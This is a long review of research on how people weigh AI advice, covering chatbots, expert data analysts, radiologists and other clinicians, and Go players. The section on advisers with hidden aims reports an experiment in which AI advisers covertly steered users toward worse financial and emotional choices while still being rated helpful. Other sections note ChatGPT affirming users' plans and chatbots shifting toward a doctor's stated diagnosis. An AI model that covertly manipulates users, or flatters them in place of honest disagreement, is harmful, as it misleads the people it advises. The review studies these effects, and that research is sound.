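The type of question may explain the difference. In Soleimanof and Neufeld's experiment, the other player had given a definite amount of money, so a conflicting estimate suggested that the participant's prediction might be wrong. A dilemma such as whether to move closer to an ageing parent depends partly on the person's values, which they may know better than any chatbot does, so they can attribute the disagreement to the chatbot's ignorance of their life. No later result can show who was right either, so they may judge the chatbot by whether it agreed with them. This is a guess, because the two experiments also differed in other ways.

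Responding in this way is a problem because people can gain confidence from the AI with little risk of losing it. In the contract example, agreement would raise the person's confidence from 80% to 90%, while disagreement would lower it to 63%. The fall is larger, but they should expect agreement 62% of the time, so the gain and loss balance out on average. If they would dismiss any disagreement, they shouldn't gain confidence from agreement either. Someone who thinks a chatbot knows too little about their life to criticise a plan should give its approval just as little weight.

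This matters more with a chatbot that usually agrees. Suppose it approves of 95% of good plans and 80% of bad ones, and a user is 80% sure their plan is good. Approval should raise their confidence to only 83%, while disapproval should cut it to 50%. The rare objection is far more informative than the usual praise, yet people in the Michigan study tended to hold objections against the AI.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

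People often have no answer of their own for an AI system to contradict, and the accurate reply is then "I don't know". Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people to see whether AI advice changes how often people give that reply.

The researchers asked all participants the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. Participants could decline to answer any question. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably make something up. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. They also tried three stronger models, which all failed on the Italian comedy but often answered the other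 questions correctly.

In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult the model declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. This time, participants declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

The other three experiments also used stored answers. In each, half the participants gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined.

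| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

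Participants in Study 2 rated their confidence after every question, which may have encouraged them to guess instead of declining to answer. Study 3 dropped the ratings and reminded participants of the payment rule on each question. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically, so participants couldn't avoid it.

Some participants must have replaced a correct answer they had, or would have reached on their own, with the AI's wrong one. Without payment, the number of correct answers fell by about two thirds. It would have stayed the same if participants had used the AI's answers only for questions they would otherwise have declined.

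In Study 2, unpaid participants were more confident with AI but got fewer questions right. Without AI, they rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average, close to the 28% of questions they got right. With AI, they got 10% right and rated their confidence at 75.9, about two and a half times as high. Marcoccia and colleagues write in their summary that confidence "nearly doubled", but that describes only the paid participants, whose ratings were 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it.

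### What payment changed

Payment made participants somewhat more careful. In Study 2, paid participants asked for the AI's advice on 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 for unpaid participants. In Study 3, the figures were 4.5 and 5.3. Payment also raised the share of correct answers by 5 to 7 percentage points when AI was available. In Study 4, the advice was always on the screen, so the improvement there suggests that paid participants overrode it more often.

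Payment did little to restore people's willingness to say "I don't know" when they had AI advice. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people decline to answer more often, but that AI advice would weaken this effect. They found no reliable sign of that weakening in any of the three experiments. In Study 3, payment increased the rate of declining by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 points with it, but participants with AI still declined far less often than those without it.

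In Study 3, the published percentages imply that paid participants without AI lost about 3 cents on average over the six questions, while those with AI lost about 36 cents. The most anyone could lose was 60 cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

Participants could reasonably have chosen to answer, because they didn't know that the researchers had picked questions on which the model would fail. Marcoccia and colleagues disagree, arguing that people can't have been delegating sensibly when the advice was usually wrong. Under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile whenever the chance of being right was above 50%, and many people would reasonably expect a chatbot to do better than that on film trivia. Without payment, there was no penalty for a wrong guess. The loss of correct answers is harder to justify, though someone who only half remembered a red and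 white shirt had some reason to doubt their memory.

The experiments also can't show that this effect is specific to AI, because no group could consult a search engine or another person. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things. They suspect the risk is greater with a language model, because a search may turn up conflicting sources while a model gives a single decisive answer. They also don't know whether people would say "I don't know" just as rarely if the AI were usually right.

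People can also become overconfident when AI improves their answers. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes research in which participants who used AI performed better than those who didn't, but overestimated their scores. They were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers, and paying them didn't correct the overestimates. People who use AI may therefore score better on average but still not know which of their answers to check.

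### Suggestions too ordinary to question

The film questions had correct answers, so a participant who remembered the film could spot a mistake. But professionals often have to choose between defensible options. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that in such work an AI agent writes the code and does the calculations, while the expert still makes the important decisions.

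Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study Anthropic published in October 2026. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the use of statistics to work out whether one thing causes another. The participants spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for farms. They had to recommend whether to extend the service to every farm or end it.

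To get there, they had to make four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity and which statistical technique to use. For each decision, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and another coin flip determined which final recommendation it would favour. Participants didn't know this. The agent argued honestly for its side, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent was instructed to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

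Because coin flips decided which option the agent favoured, good judgement alone would lead participants to agree with it only half the time on average. Without the coin flips, an expert and an agent might agree more often because one option is better. On the four decisions about method, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. This means they chose a given option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% when it favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points.

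Some participants took a side before they heard the agent's view. They were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent then disagreed than if it agreed. This is a strong response compared with many judge-advisor experiments, in which people move only part of the way towards the advice. Switching may have been easier because both options were sound, so no one had to admit a mistake. The agent was also doing much of the practical work, and some participants may have gone along with it to save time.

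The agent's effect on the final recommendation was less clear (17 points, not statistically significant). But the researchers could correctly predict 82% of the recommendations from the agent's leanings on the four earlier decisions alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that the agent influenced the conclusion mostly through choices about method. Experts who checked only its final recommendation could have missed most of its influence.

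Claude Code's suggestions were unlikely to surprise a trained analyst, because it recommended defensible methods, gave good reasons for them, and fitted how analysts already saw the problem. In the number puzzle that di Prisco and Dello Russo used, by contrast, the AI's suggestion broke an obvious pattern, and most people refused it. People may have checked Claude Code's suggestions less because nothing prompted them to, but this is an interpretation, since Herdagdelen and colleagues didn't compare ordinary suggestions with surprising ones.

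A confident AI can also discourage checking. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, people put in less effort when the AI was confident, even though they gave its predictions too little weight overall.

### The cost of following a defensible suggestion

The agent's options weren't wrong, so these analysts were not overreliant in the usual sense. An expert who avoided the agent to protect their independence might have produced worse work. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, serious flaws in method or code appeared in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, and the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it.

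This becomes a problem when many people use the same agent. Suppose five analysts work separately on a question where experts are evenly split between two methods. Without AI, the chance that all five choose the same method is about 6%. If they all use an agent that recommends the same method, and each follows the recommendation 86% of the time, the chance rises to 47%. Readers of the five reports may think the analysts agreed independently, when much of the agreement came from one model's recommendation.

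Expertise may not stop people from following an AI agent. 凤凰网 reports that research experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI did not reliably change how far participants followed the agent. With 50 people, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect.

Expertise looked more useful in a smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), in which 20 professionals thought aloud while using an AI agent to complete a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often divided the task into parts and examined the agent's work, even though this meant finishing less of the test.

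The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of decision. Experts can recognise an invalid solution, but their skill protects them less against following the agent's preference for a sound method, because there is no error to find.

### Did the experts notice?

After the task, participants explained their choices. Of the 50, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

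The results don't quite support KIberblick's headline that the experts followed the agent without noticing. People explaining their choice of statistical method usually give reasons for it rather than say who first suggested it. Participants also remembered most of their decisions accurately. If an argument persuaded them, they could sincerely regard the conclusion as their own, as students do with arguments they learned from a textbook. Herdagdelen and colleagues accept that participants may have been persuaded or may simply have gone along.

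The omission still matters to anyone who reads such a report. A manager, for example, can't tell from an analyst's reasons whether a recommendation reflects the analyst's independent judgement, because the agent gives the same reasons.

Evidence of unnoticed influence is stronger for writing tools. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and fracking. When an autocomplete tool suggested phrases that favoured one side, their opinions moved toward that side without their noticing. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that the research appeared in *Science Advances*. People may not think of an autocomplete suggestion as advice, so they have little reason to weigh it against their own opinion.

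### Advisers with hidden aims

Claude Code argued for options that were reasonable, though chosen at random. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025; published in *PNAS* in September 2026) studied a more harmful case, in which an AI adviser secretly favoured an option that was worse for the user. The 233 participants rated their options in financial and emotional scenarios before and after talking to an adviser.

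Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises results showing that advisers with hidden aims made the odds of preferring a worse option roughly 5 to 8 times higher. Preferences for those options rose by up to 38 percentage points in financial scenarios and 20 points in emotional ones. Some participants said, unprompted, that the adviser might have had other motives.

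Most people still found these advisers helpful. In the emotional scenarios, 86.5% called one adviser with a hidden aim helpful and 75.6% said the same of the other, compared with 87.2% for a neutral adviser. The gaps were larger in the financial scenarios, where the figures were 86.8% and 78.9% for the advisers with hidden aims and 97.5% for the neutral one. A company that measured only user satisfaction could easily miss an adviser that works against its users.

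The scenarios were hypothetical, so participants did not have to spend money or act on the preferences they stated. They might have been more careful with a real purchase.

### Advice that people liked but didn't act on

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a real lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another person, and others decided alone. The analysis covers 572 people, including those who acted as advisers.

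On a seven-point scale, participants rated ChatGPT 5.64 for trustworthiness and the human advisers 4.35. They also found ChatGPT's advice more rational and more convincing. ChatGPT wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, while the human advisers wrote about 65.

Average donations were £25.80 after a conversation with ChatGPT, £28.30 after one with a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant. Confidence in the decision didn't differ reliably between the groups either.

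This is weak evidence that AI advice has no effect. Given the margins of error around the averages, a conversation with ChatGPT could have lowered donations by up to about £10 or raised them by up to about £1, compared with no advice. There is somewhat stronger evidence that ChatGPT and the human advisers had equal effects.

A likely reason for the similar donations is that both kinds of adviser gave similar recommendations. When they suggested an amount, the average was £36.70 for ChatGPT and £35.90 for the human advisers. ChatGPT affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers, and never openly challenged a plan.

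When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly how to divide the money, outside these conversations, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. Maier and colleagues conclude that it suggested less in the conversations because it accommodated the user's point of view. Participants may therefore have influenced ChatGPT's recommendation more than it influenced their donations.

This helps to reconcile the experiment with those in which AI advice had large effects. Herdagdelen and colleagues gave their agent a side to argue for, and the chatbot in the index-fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues promoted a particular fund. An adviser that consistently pushes in one direction can shift a group's average, while one that adapts to each person may change some decisions without moving the average, for example by persuading one participant to give £20 more and another to give £20 less. In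 the donation experiment, five participants changed their planned donations by more than £50 after talking to an adviser. Four lowered them and one raised them.

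## How doctors respond when an AI reading contradicts theirs

Doctors differ from the people in most advice experiments because they have years of training, little time, and patients who may suffer if they are wrong. Many radiologists read a scan and form an opinion before clicking a button to see what an AI system found, a process that resembles the judge-advisor design.

### Three departments in one hospital

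Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital. From January 2019 they spent ten months watching more than 1,000 diagnoses. One department used an AI tool to find lung cancer on CT scans, and another used one to find breast cancer on mammograms. A third used one to estimate children's bone age from hand X-rays, to check whether they were developing normally. The tools' results came without explanations, and in all three departments they differed from the radiologist's judgment in most of the cases observed.

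Only the lung radiologists regularly examined the AI's results. When the tool marked a spot they hadn't noticed, they zoomed in, changed the contrast, scrolled through neighbouring slices and looked at the patient's older scans. One radiologist saw three marks he hadn't expected, dismissed one and added the other two to his diagnosis.

The breast radiologists usually glanced at a contradictory result and dismissed it. They each read more than 100 patients' images on a typical day and spent under three minutes on each patient. Their tool also kept marking scars and other harmless tissue. The bone-age radiologists tried to understand their tool but rarely changed their minds. They had only one X-ray to look at again. The tool gave ages such as 11 years 8 months, while their reference book had one picture per year, so they couldn't tell where the extra precision came from.

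Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that radiologists examine AI results more when the tool reduces their uncertainty, when they have time, and when they have other evidence to check the results against. The study covered only three departments in one hospital, so it cannot show which of these conditions mattered most. Using AI took extra time in all three departments, even on simple cases.

The lung department's responses were the most engaged, but this doesn't show that its diagnoses were the most accurate, since the researchers lacked full information about patients' later outcomes. The breast radiologists may have had good reason to dismiss their tool. In the source model, a system that repeatedly marks harmless tissue has a high *a*, so another mark from it is weak evidence of cancer.

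### An accurate AI that didn't help on average

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured how AI predictions affect radiologists' accuracy. They asked 227 radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays with or without the AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. Many of the conditions have no definitive test, so they compared each answer with the combined judgement of five chest specialists.

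The AI, an algorithm from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. When they saw its predictions, they moved their own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's and took 4% longer, but were no more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, or when the radiologist had been unsure. They reduced accuracy when the AI's prediction was uncertain, or when the radiologist had been confident that a condition was absent.

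Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own information. That alone couldn't have made their decisions worse, because a move in the right direction, even if too small, still brings them closer to the best answer. But they also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray.

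Suppose a radiologist thinks the odds of a disease are even, then sees a shadow that raises them to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The AI also reports 75% because of the same shadow. If the AI's estimate is based on nothing else, the radiologist should stay at 75%. Counting the shadow twice would raise the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%, which could lead to unnecessary treatment when waiting was the right decision.

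Because of these mistakes, the researchers calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. If radiologists correctly combined their own judgment with the AI's reading, many more cases would go to radiologists with AI help. The best division of cases depends on the AI system, so these results are a poor guide to how a hospital should use a newer one.

### Wrong scores and missing marks

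In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the AI is plainly wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

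| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to rate, which could explain some of the gap.

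AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers assessed the same 60 mammography cases twice, first unaided and then six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. With the tool, the median share of cancers that readers caught among those the AI had missed fell from 71% to 39%. On healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%.

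The readers rejected many false alarms but were badly misled when the AI failed to mark a cancer. This may be because readers can inspect what the AI marks, while a missing mark can reassure them without giving them anything to check. The lung radiologists Lebovitz and colleagues observed also felt more confident when their tool found nothing. Eye tracking showed that readers looked slightly less intently at the missed cancers, but the change seems too small to explain the whole drop. They may have seen some of the cancers and judged them harmless.

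### How often doctors switch

These experiments show how accuracy changes, but not always how often doctors give up their own answers. The stricter reliance score described earlier, which covers only disagreements, measures this.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer 16 written questions each about skin disease. After answering each question, the physicians saw a language model's answer and its sources, then decided whether to revise their own. When the physician was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in 110 of 171 cases (64%). When the physician was right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%). Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

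In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 clinicians each diagnosed 100 ear images, then diagnosed the same images three months later when they could see an AI's diagnoses. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings, and their second matched the AI's in 79% of those. The published counts imply that when the AI was right and the clinicians had been wrong, they switched to its answer about 85% of the time. When the AI was wrong and they had been right, they switched to a wrong answer about 30% of the time.

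Some of these changes had nothing to do with the AI. In Yi and colleagues' study, clinicians changed 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones, but the AI had agreed with the original diagnosis in 33 of those cases. People often give different answers when they read the same image again months later. Neither study had a randomised comparison group that reconsidered its answers without AI.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) randomised whether doctors saw the AI's advice. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an AI assistant suggested diagnoses. In about half of the consultations, the researchers hid the suggestions but still recorded them. When the AI was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion 56% of the time if the suggestion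 was visible and 39% of the time if it was hidden.

The hidden suggestions show how often doctors and the AI make the same mistake independently. Taking this into account, the best estimate of the AI's effect is only 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (P = 0.09). The assistant still seemed useful overall, since doctors included a correct diagnosis among up to three diagnoses in 75% of consultations with it and 62% without it. One of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

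Harm can also be rare because the AI seldom errs. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. By the study's strict definition, harm occurred in 12 of those 120, when pathologists adopted the AI's wrong answer. That is 0.2% of all readings, but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong.

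### One hundred disagreements

Whether switching to the AI's answer helps depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the doctor. Suppose a doctor and an AI give different answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one is right each time. The doctor switches 60% of the time, both when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

If the AI is right in 80 of the 100 cases, the doctor corrects 48 mistakes and gives up 12 right answers, a net gain of 36. If it is right in only 20, the doctor corrects 12 mistakes and gives up 48 right answers, a net loss of 36. The last column uses the rates Chanda and colleagues found, with doctors switching 64% of the time when the AI was right and 35% when it was wrong.

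| Cases in which the AI is right | Mistakes corrected at 60% | Right answers lost at 60% | Net change at 60% | Net change at 64% and 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 48 | 12 | +36 | +44 |
| 60 | 36 | 24 | +12 | +24 |
| 40 | 24 | 36 | −12 | +5 |
| 20 | 12 | 48 | −36 | −15 |

A doctor who is equally likely to switch to the AI's reading whether it is right or wrong benefits only if the AI is right in more than half of the disagreements. A doctor who can partly tell good advice from bad still benefits when the AI is right in a little over 35 of them. This assumes the switching rates stay the same, but doctors might switch less often if they noticed the AI getting worse.

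An AI can be much less accurate when it disagrees with a doctor than it is overall. Suppose a doctor and an AI are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, only the doctor is right in 90 and only the AI is right in another 90. The AI is right in half of these 180 disagreements, so switching to its answer at random would not make the doctor more accurate on average.

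### Experience

By the same arithmetic, an experienced doctor should often switch less. If an AI is right 95% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the doctor's, it will be right in about 89% of its disagreements with a doctor who is right 70% of the time, but only about 68% of its disagreements with one who is right 90% of the time.

Experienced doctors can still switch to the AI's answer too rarely. In the ear study, professors followed the AI in 66% of disagreements, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. When the professors rejected the AI's answer, their final diagnosis was right only 42% of the time. Their final accuracy was 89.7%, below the senior residents' 93.8% and the AI's 95%. Junior residents were right in only 17% of the cases where they rejected the AI's answer, so they too would have done better to follow it more often.

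These results probably favour the AI. Two ear specialists had labelled the images, and the researchers kept only those on which the specialists agreed. That may have removed the difficult cases in which a professor's judgement would have been most useful. The study also included only three professors.

Experts can also make mistakes after seeing a correct AI suggestion. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports on doctors who examined images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. When the AI was right, experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct decision, while non-experts were more likely to correct a mistake.

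Differences between professions and tasks may matter as much as experience. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice.

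### Order of reading

The radiologists in Lebovitz and colleagues' study had to form an opinion before they saw the AI's, a procedure also tested outside medicine. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether this procedure helps doctors who use a language model. They randomly assigned 70 doctors to see GPT-4's analysis of difficult cases either before or after giving their own.

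Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's answer before giving their own and 82% when they saw it afterwards, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both groups did better than the 75% that doctors scored with conventional resources before seeing it. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment, the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9% better. In the other group, scores on that part rose in 52 cases after doctors saw the AI's answer, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

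Doctors who commit to an answer may revise it too little. In this trial, the AI's advice may also have depended on whether doctors consulted it first or second. Doctors in the AI-second group pasted their answers into the chat, and Everett and colleagues saw signs that these influenced the model's analysis, even though the researchers had instructed it to assess the case independently first. The trial therefore can't separate the doctors' contribution to the difference from the model's.

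### Liability

A radiologist told Lebovitz and colleagues that doctors still look closely at cases because "you're still responsible". Another said that if something on a mammogram worried them, they couldn't skip a biopsy just because the AI hadn't marked it. But in the later mammography experiment, readers missed many cancers that the AI left unmarked, even though they had caught them before.

Fear of blame might make doctors stick to their own suspicions more firmly in practice than in an experiment, where a missed cancer harms nobody. None of these experiments tested this by varying who would be liable. Agarwal and colleagues gave some radiologists, chosen at random, the chance to earn $120 for accuracy. This didn't significantly change the results, but the effect of a small bonus is weak evidence of how doctors would respond to the threat of a lawsuit.

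Liability could also push doctors to follow the AI. If a hospital records every AI suggestion, doctors may find it harder to defend overruling a correct one than following an incorrect one. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that requiring doctors to explain why they overruled an AI might encourage them to examine its results, though they didn't test such a rule.

### From image readers to conversational models

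The same general pattern holds for language models, with doctors correcting many mistakes after good advice and abandoning some right answers after bad advice. The switching rates probably differ, because they depend on the task, the system and what it shows the doctor. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers on the chest X-ray study, told Radiology Today that evidence from narrow AI tools may not apply to more general ones, though he was also promoting his own company's general system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, says fluent, confident language plausibly makes doctors more likely to defer to an AI, but it found no study that had tested this directly.

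As with chest X-rays, access to an accurate language model doesn't guarantee better decisions. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with access to GPT-4 didn't reason significantly better than those with conventional resources, even though GPT-4 performed strongly alone.

A language model can show its sources. In the skin disease study, physicians who thought at least one source supported the AI's answer adopted correct advice in 77% of cases, compared with 34% when they thought none did. But they also gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported the wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 when they didn't. A passage about the right disease can look convincing even if it doesn't support the AI's answer. The physicians rated the sources after seeing that answer, so those who already found it persuasive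 may have read the sources more generously.

Doctors can also question a language model, which the radiologists in Lebovitz and colleagues' study couldn't do with their tools, but many doctors don't. In Everett and colleagues' trial, 14 of the 43 doctors who saw the AI second never asked it anything beyond the required prompt, yet all 14 changed at least one answer after reading its analysis.

An image reader that analyses a scan automatically can't adjust its result to match the radiologist's opinion, but a chatbot that has been given the doctor's diagnosis can shift its answer toward that diagnosis. The doctor would then see fewer disagreements.

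There is less evidence from real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those who didn't. The paper calls this compelling evidence that doctors weren't directly adopting the chatbot's text. But notes can look similar overall even if the chatbot changed some diagnoses, and the comparison doesn't separate out the cases in which the doctor and the chatbot disagreed.

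## How people learn and keep strategies that an AI discovered

A doctor who sees an AI's reading of every scan may make better diagnoses without learning anything from it. But the rules forbid professional players of the board game Go to consult a program during a match, so if their play improves after they study with an AI system, they must have learned something.

### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Lee and other experts expected him to win every game, but AlphaGo won 4–1.

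The most famous moment came at move 37 of the second game. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes the move as an exceptionally strong, novel idea that surprised both Lee and the commentators. It seemed to go against long-standing Go traditions. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022). For a commentator who expected AlphaGo to play like a person and made the same estimate, the move would have carried about 13 bits of Shannon surprise.

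Weak Go programs play moves that no professional would choose, so a move's rarity doesn't show whether it is good. AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol gave players a reason to take its strange moves seriously. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) quotes Lee as saying that AlphaGo made him "question human creativity". He wondered whether the moves he had known were the right ones, and decided he had to study Go more.

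### Seventy years of professional moves

To find out whether professionals in general changed how they played, Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game, because an earlier study, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), suggested that players had learned from AI mostly early in the game.

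They measured the quality of each move with KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. KataGo chose its best move in the same position, then estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the player made. The quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player scores 97.

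A game's novelty score is 60 minus the number of the first move that made its sequence of moves unlike that of any earlier game in the dataset. A game that became new at move 10 scores 50, and one that became new at move 8 scores 52.

The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after programs overtook people in 2016 and 2017. Novelty had been falling, because it gets harder to play a new sequence early in a game as the record of past games grows. Novelty then jumped, as players began leaving known sequences sooner.

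Novel moves also got better. After adjusting for the player and the stage of the game, Shin and colleagues estimate that these moves used to score 0.61 points lower than other moves, and later only 0.09 points lower. Novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

These figures don't show that novelty caused most of the improvement. The measure counts at most one move per game as novel, or about one in 60, so the extra improvement in those moves raises the average by only about 0.01 points. If novelty contributed much more than that, it must have done so by improving the moves that followed. Shin and colleagues leave to future research whether AI made players better by making their moves more novel.

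### Copied moves and new ones

Players might have improved just by memorising the AI's moves. Shin and colleagues ran several tests to see whether copying could explain all of the improvement, but they don't estimate what share it explains.

About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the quality of the remaining moves also rose after 2016. The quality of moves 21 to 50 rose too, even though 99% of games were already new by move 21, so players could hardly have memorised an answer to the exact position. Quality also rose on moves made right after an opponent departed from KataGo's choice, when a memorised sequence would no longer have been useful.

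The researchers tested novelty in a similar way. Players left known sequences earlier even when only new moves that differed from KataGo's choice were counted. The researchers also added 600,000 moves from games an AI had played against itself and treated them as if they had been played before 2016, so that copying one of those sequences no longer counted as novel. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

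This is good evidence that players did more than memorise KataGo's top-ranked moves. It is weaker evidence that they came up with the other moves themselves, because Go programs show several good moves for each position and different programs can rank different moves highest. A player who learned another program's second choice would count as having departed from the AI. The 600,000 added moves also cover only a tiny part of what players could have explored with a program at home.

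### Where and for whom play improved

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, looked more closely at the years around the change. They studied the first 30 moves of each of 24,973 games that 1,241 professionals played between 2015 and 2019, or 749,190 moves in total. They compared play before and after February 2017, when the developer Gian-Carlo Pascutto updated a program called Leela with methods like AlphaGo's. Leela then became the first publicly available program stronger than the best humans.

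Before then, a professional's average move reduced the chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. Afterwards, this loss fell by about 0.76 points, or roughly 30%. Players also chose the program's best move more often. Serious errors, which Choi and colleagues define as moves that cut the chance of winning by at least 10 points, fell by about a third.

The average quality of players' moves stayed fairly flat until the Leela update, although they had known about move 37 for almost a year by then. It seems they needed more than a few brilliant examples. Programs like Leela show several good moves for any position, the chance of winning after each, and the likely replies. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player in 2020, said that he used one to study his positions and predict opponents' early moves. Before such programs, players replayed their games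 together and argued about which moves had been mistakes. Shin said that the programs made this almost meaningless because they score each mistake.

The improvement was largest in the opening. Choi and colleagues compared stages of the game by measuring how much more players under 27 improved than older players. The difference averaged 0.20 points per move over the first 30 moves and 0.05 over the first 180, which implies about 0.02 points per move for moves 31 to 180.

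Choi and colleagues suggest that players learned most in the opening because it is the most uncertain stage. With so few stones on the board, players can't work out where each move leads, so they used to rely on conventional openings. But the opening is also the easiest stage to memorise, because the same positions come up often. The pattern is therefore as consistent with copying the AI's moves as with deeper understanding.

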